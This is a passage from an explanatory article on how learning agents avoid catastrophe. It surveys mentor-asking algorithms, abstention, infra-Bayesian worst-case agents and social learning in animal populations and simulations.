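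Their agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action. It takes the action only if the mentor has recommended the same one in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve the learning algorithm. When states differ along a single dimension, "sufficiently similar" means within a distance of 1 ÷ √*T*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million.

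The method assumes that advice for one state works in similar ones. A doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, for example, probably applies to a spot of 3.1 millimetres. Using advice from a nearby state changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant, *L*, times the distance between the two states. If *L* is 2 and the distance is 0.01, using that advice adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

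Under these assumptions, the catastrophe regret and the frequency of questions both fall to zero, and the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. But the agent may ask for help very often if states vary along many dimensions. Leaving out constant factors, the upper limit on questions in a million steps is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten. The agent must also recognise every unfamiliar state, because it will not ask for help if it mistakes a deadly mushroom for a familiar one. The researchers acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar states is an unsolved problem.

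Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, even an algorithm with access to a mentor must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can do better when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

Other agents use different rules for deciding when to ask. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bases the decision on how much the agent could lose. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted average reward falls to −1 or lower.

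If *L* is 1,000 and the agent sees a probability *p* of losing that amount at every future step, its prediction is at most 1 − 1,001 × *p*. The mentor therefore takes over once *p* reaches about 0.2 per cent, a threshold similar to the impala's. After a long run of good rewards, the agent considers such a loss very unlikely in familiar situations, but not in new ones.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. If *L* is large enough, the agent will also never be the first to cause a catastrophe that has a short formal description. Each additional bit in the description doubles the *L* required. However, no computer could run the ideal agent exactly. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may leave useful discoveries to its mentors.

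### Holding back without a mentor

A human mentor may not be available for every machine. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a learner that can do nothing instead. In each round it receives a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or acts on a policy it already has. Acting earns at most 1 unit but can cause an unlimited loss. The learner is given one familiar situation in which its policy works. The reward for acting can change by up to *L* units for each unit of distance from that situation, and abstaining provides no information about this reward.

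Liaw and Plaut prove that such a learner needs caution. If half of all situations are at distance 2 from the familiar one, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. If acting earns 1 − *L* × distance, a learner that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first does not solve this, because the learner would still act without considering how unfamiliar the situation is. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every option make this mistake.

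They also prove that caution cannot always keep average regret low. Suppose there are *T* rounds and every situation is at distance *T*. Each action earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − *L* × *T* in another. With an *L* of 1 and 1,000 rounds, a learner that never acts forgoes 1,000 units in the first world, while a learner that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. As with the mushroom, no rule can guarantee low average regret in both worlds.

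Caution works if most situations are not too unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a distance of ln *T*, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. It divides this trusted region into small cells and stops acting in any cell where acting has proved harmful. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the share outside the trusted region shrinks as *T* grows, and the average regret falls to zero.

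This can be slow, because the radius is only 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. If the share of situations beyond a distance *r* is 1 ÷ *r*, the learner has to abstain in about 14 per cent of rounds when there are 1,000 and about 7 per cent when there are a million.

The result holds only if doing nothing is safe. An animal that refuses all food will starve, and a car in fast traffic cannot stop steering. The model also has no truly final losses, since, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, a long enough run can make up for any single error. Inside its trusted region, the learner relies on surviving its mistakes, much as a rat relies on surviving a small dose of poison.

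### Guarding against the worst case

A learner may know which worlds are possible but have no good basis for assigning them probabilities. Economists and philosophers call this Knightian uncertainty. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and deciding under such uncertainty, the learner should choose the action with the best average result in the worst of the possible worlds.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 unit 70 per cent of the time and the other does so 30 per cent of the time, but the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 units when it pulls the lever that gives rewards more often. The loss does not end the game,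 so it is not a trap in the strict sense.

The researchers compared the worst-case agent with Bayesian agents that started with correct or wrong estimates of how common risky worlds were. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward:

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4.0% | 9.6 |
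| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures fit games of 100 choices in which the dangerous lever had a 1 per cent chance of causing the large loss each time. In a risky world, that lever would earn −9.3 units on average, compared with 0.3 for the other, but in a safe world it would earn 0.4 units more than the other. A Bayesian agent should therefore avoid it only if the probability of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent. The agent with the wrong prior started at 1 per cent, so it kept choosing the dangerous lever, and each harmless result made it more confident that the world was safe.

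The worst-case agent compares −9.3 with 0.3 and chooses the lever with the smaller reward, however unlikely the risky world is. When most worlds were safe, this caution made it lose almost 40 units in a typical game, about 100 times the median regret of the Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The worst-case rule is therefore useful mainly when the prior might be badly wrong and the possible loss is large.

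The agent's designers still have to supply the list of possible worlds. The agent would choose the dangerous lever if they left out the risky worlds, and it would have no safe choice if they added worlds in which the other lever was dangerous. Aryal and colleagues present their agent as a proof of concept for small problems, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

### What a population can afford to lose

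If 100 animals find the mushroom, one can eat it while the others watch. In the fatal world, the group loses one animal and the 1,000 units it would have eaten, or 1 per cent of the group's total. In the harmless world, the other 99 start eating the mushroom a day late and lose 198 of a possible 300,000 units. The group does well in both worlds, which no solitary learner can do, but the animal that eats first has no better guarantee than it would have alone.

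Animals can lose unnecessary caution, as well as avoid fatal mistakes, by watching others. House sparrows can learn from other sparrows to be less wary of new things, and rooks overcome their wariness in groups, according to *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*. Mineka's monkeys instead learned to fear snakes by watching others, without being bitten.

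In *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016) simulated how such learning evolves alongside inherited biases. Agents in populations of 100 chose repeatedly among ten options, up to seven of which were dangerous. A dangerous option killed the agent half of the time. Agents could inherit a bias for or against each option, which the model added to the reward they expected from it. If an agent expected the same reward from every option, a bias of −5 on one of them would reduce its chance of choosing that option from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent.

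The biases sharply reduced deaths but generally lowered agents' rewards, because the agents tried fewer options. Some agents also learned from their parents, from watching others, or from both. Parents that relied only on their own experience could not warn their young about fatal options, because discovering one killed them. Those that also watched others could see which options were fatal and pass this on. The combination of learning from parents and watching others did best in changing environments.

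Inherited biases contributed little when the dangers changed over time. These simulations could include only one dangerous option, because the populations collapsed when there were more.

Natural selection spreads its losses over a population in the same way, but offers no guarantee to any individual. In the earlier example of bold and wary animals, a danger prior spread only after excess deaths equal to several times the population. An agent that asks a mentor has a limit on its own risk if the assumptions hold. This difference matters to anyone who operates a single irreplaceable machine.

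### Simulated deaths

Selection needs some agents to fail, and in simulation they can do so without destroying real machines. Grbic and Risi evolved their instinct network this way. Designers can discard the failed agents and keep only what they learned from the failures. Whether this protects a real machine depends on how closely the simulation matches the machine's environment.

The simulation must include the danger and the cues that precede it. A robot that evolved to avoid simulated cliffs will be no safer at a real one if the edge looks different through its camera. A response that is safe in the simulation must also be safe in reality. If simulated brakes stop a car on ice as quickly as on a dry road, the car will learn to brake too late for real ice.

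The simulated danger must also be as frequent and as severe as the real one. If only 1 per cent of worlds in the lever game were risky, an agent trained to maximise its average reward would learn to choose the lever with the higher reward. If it then worked where 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it would behave like the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. Millions more simulated deaths would not correct this, because they would only make its estimate of the wrong risk more precise.

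Plaut and colleagues doubt that agents can do all their learning in a laboratory, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not include. It would then still need to ask for help or hold back.

For some known dangers, though, simulation can do more than natural selection, which cannot encode fear of a disaster that kills every variant. A programmer can record what happened before all the simulated agents died, change the agents and run the disaster again.
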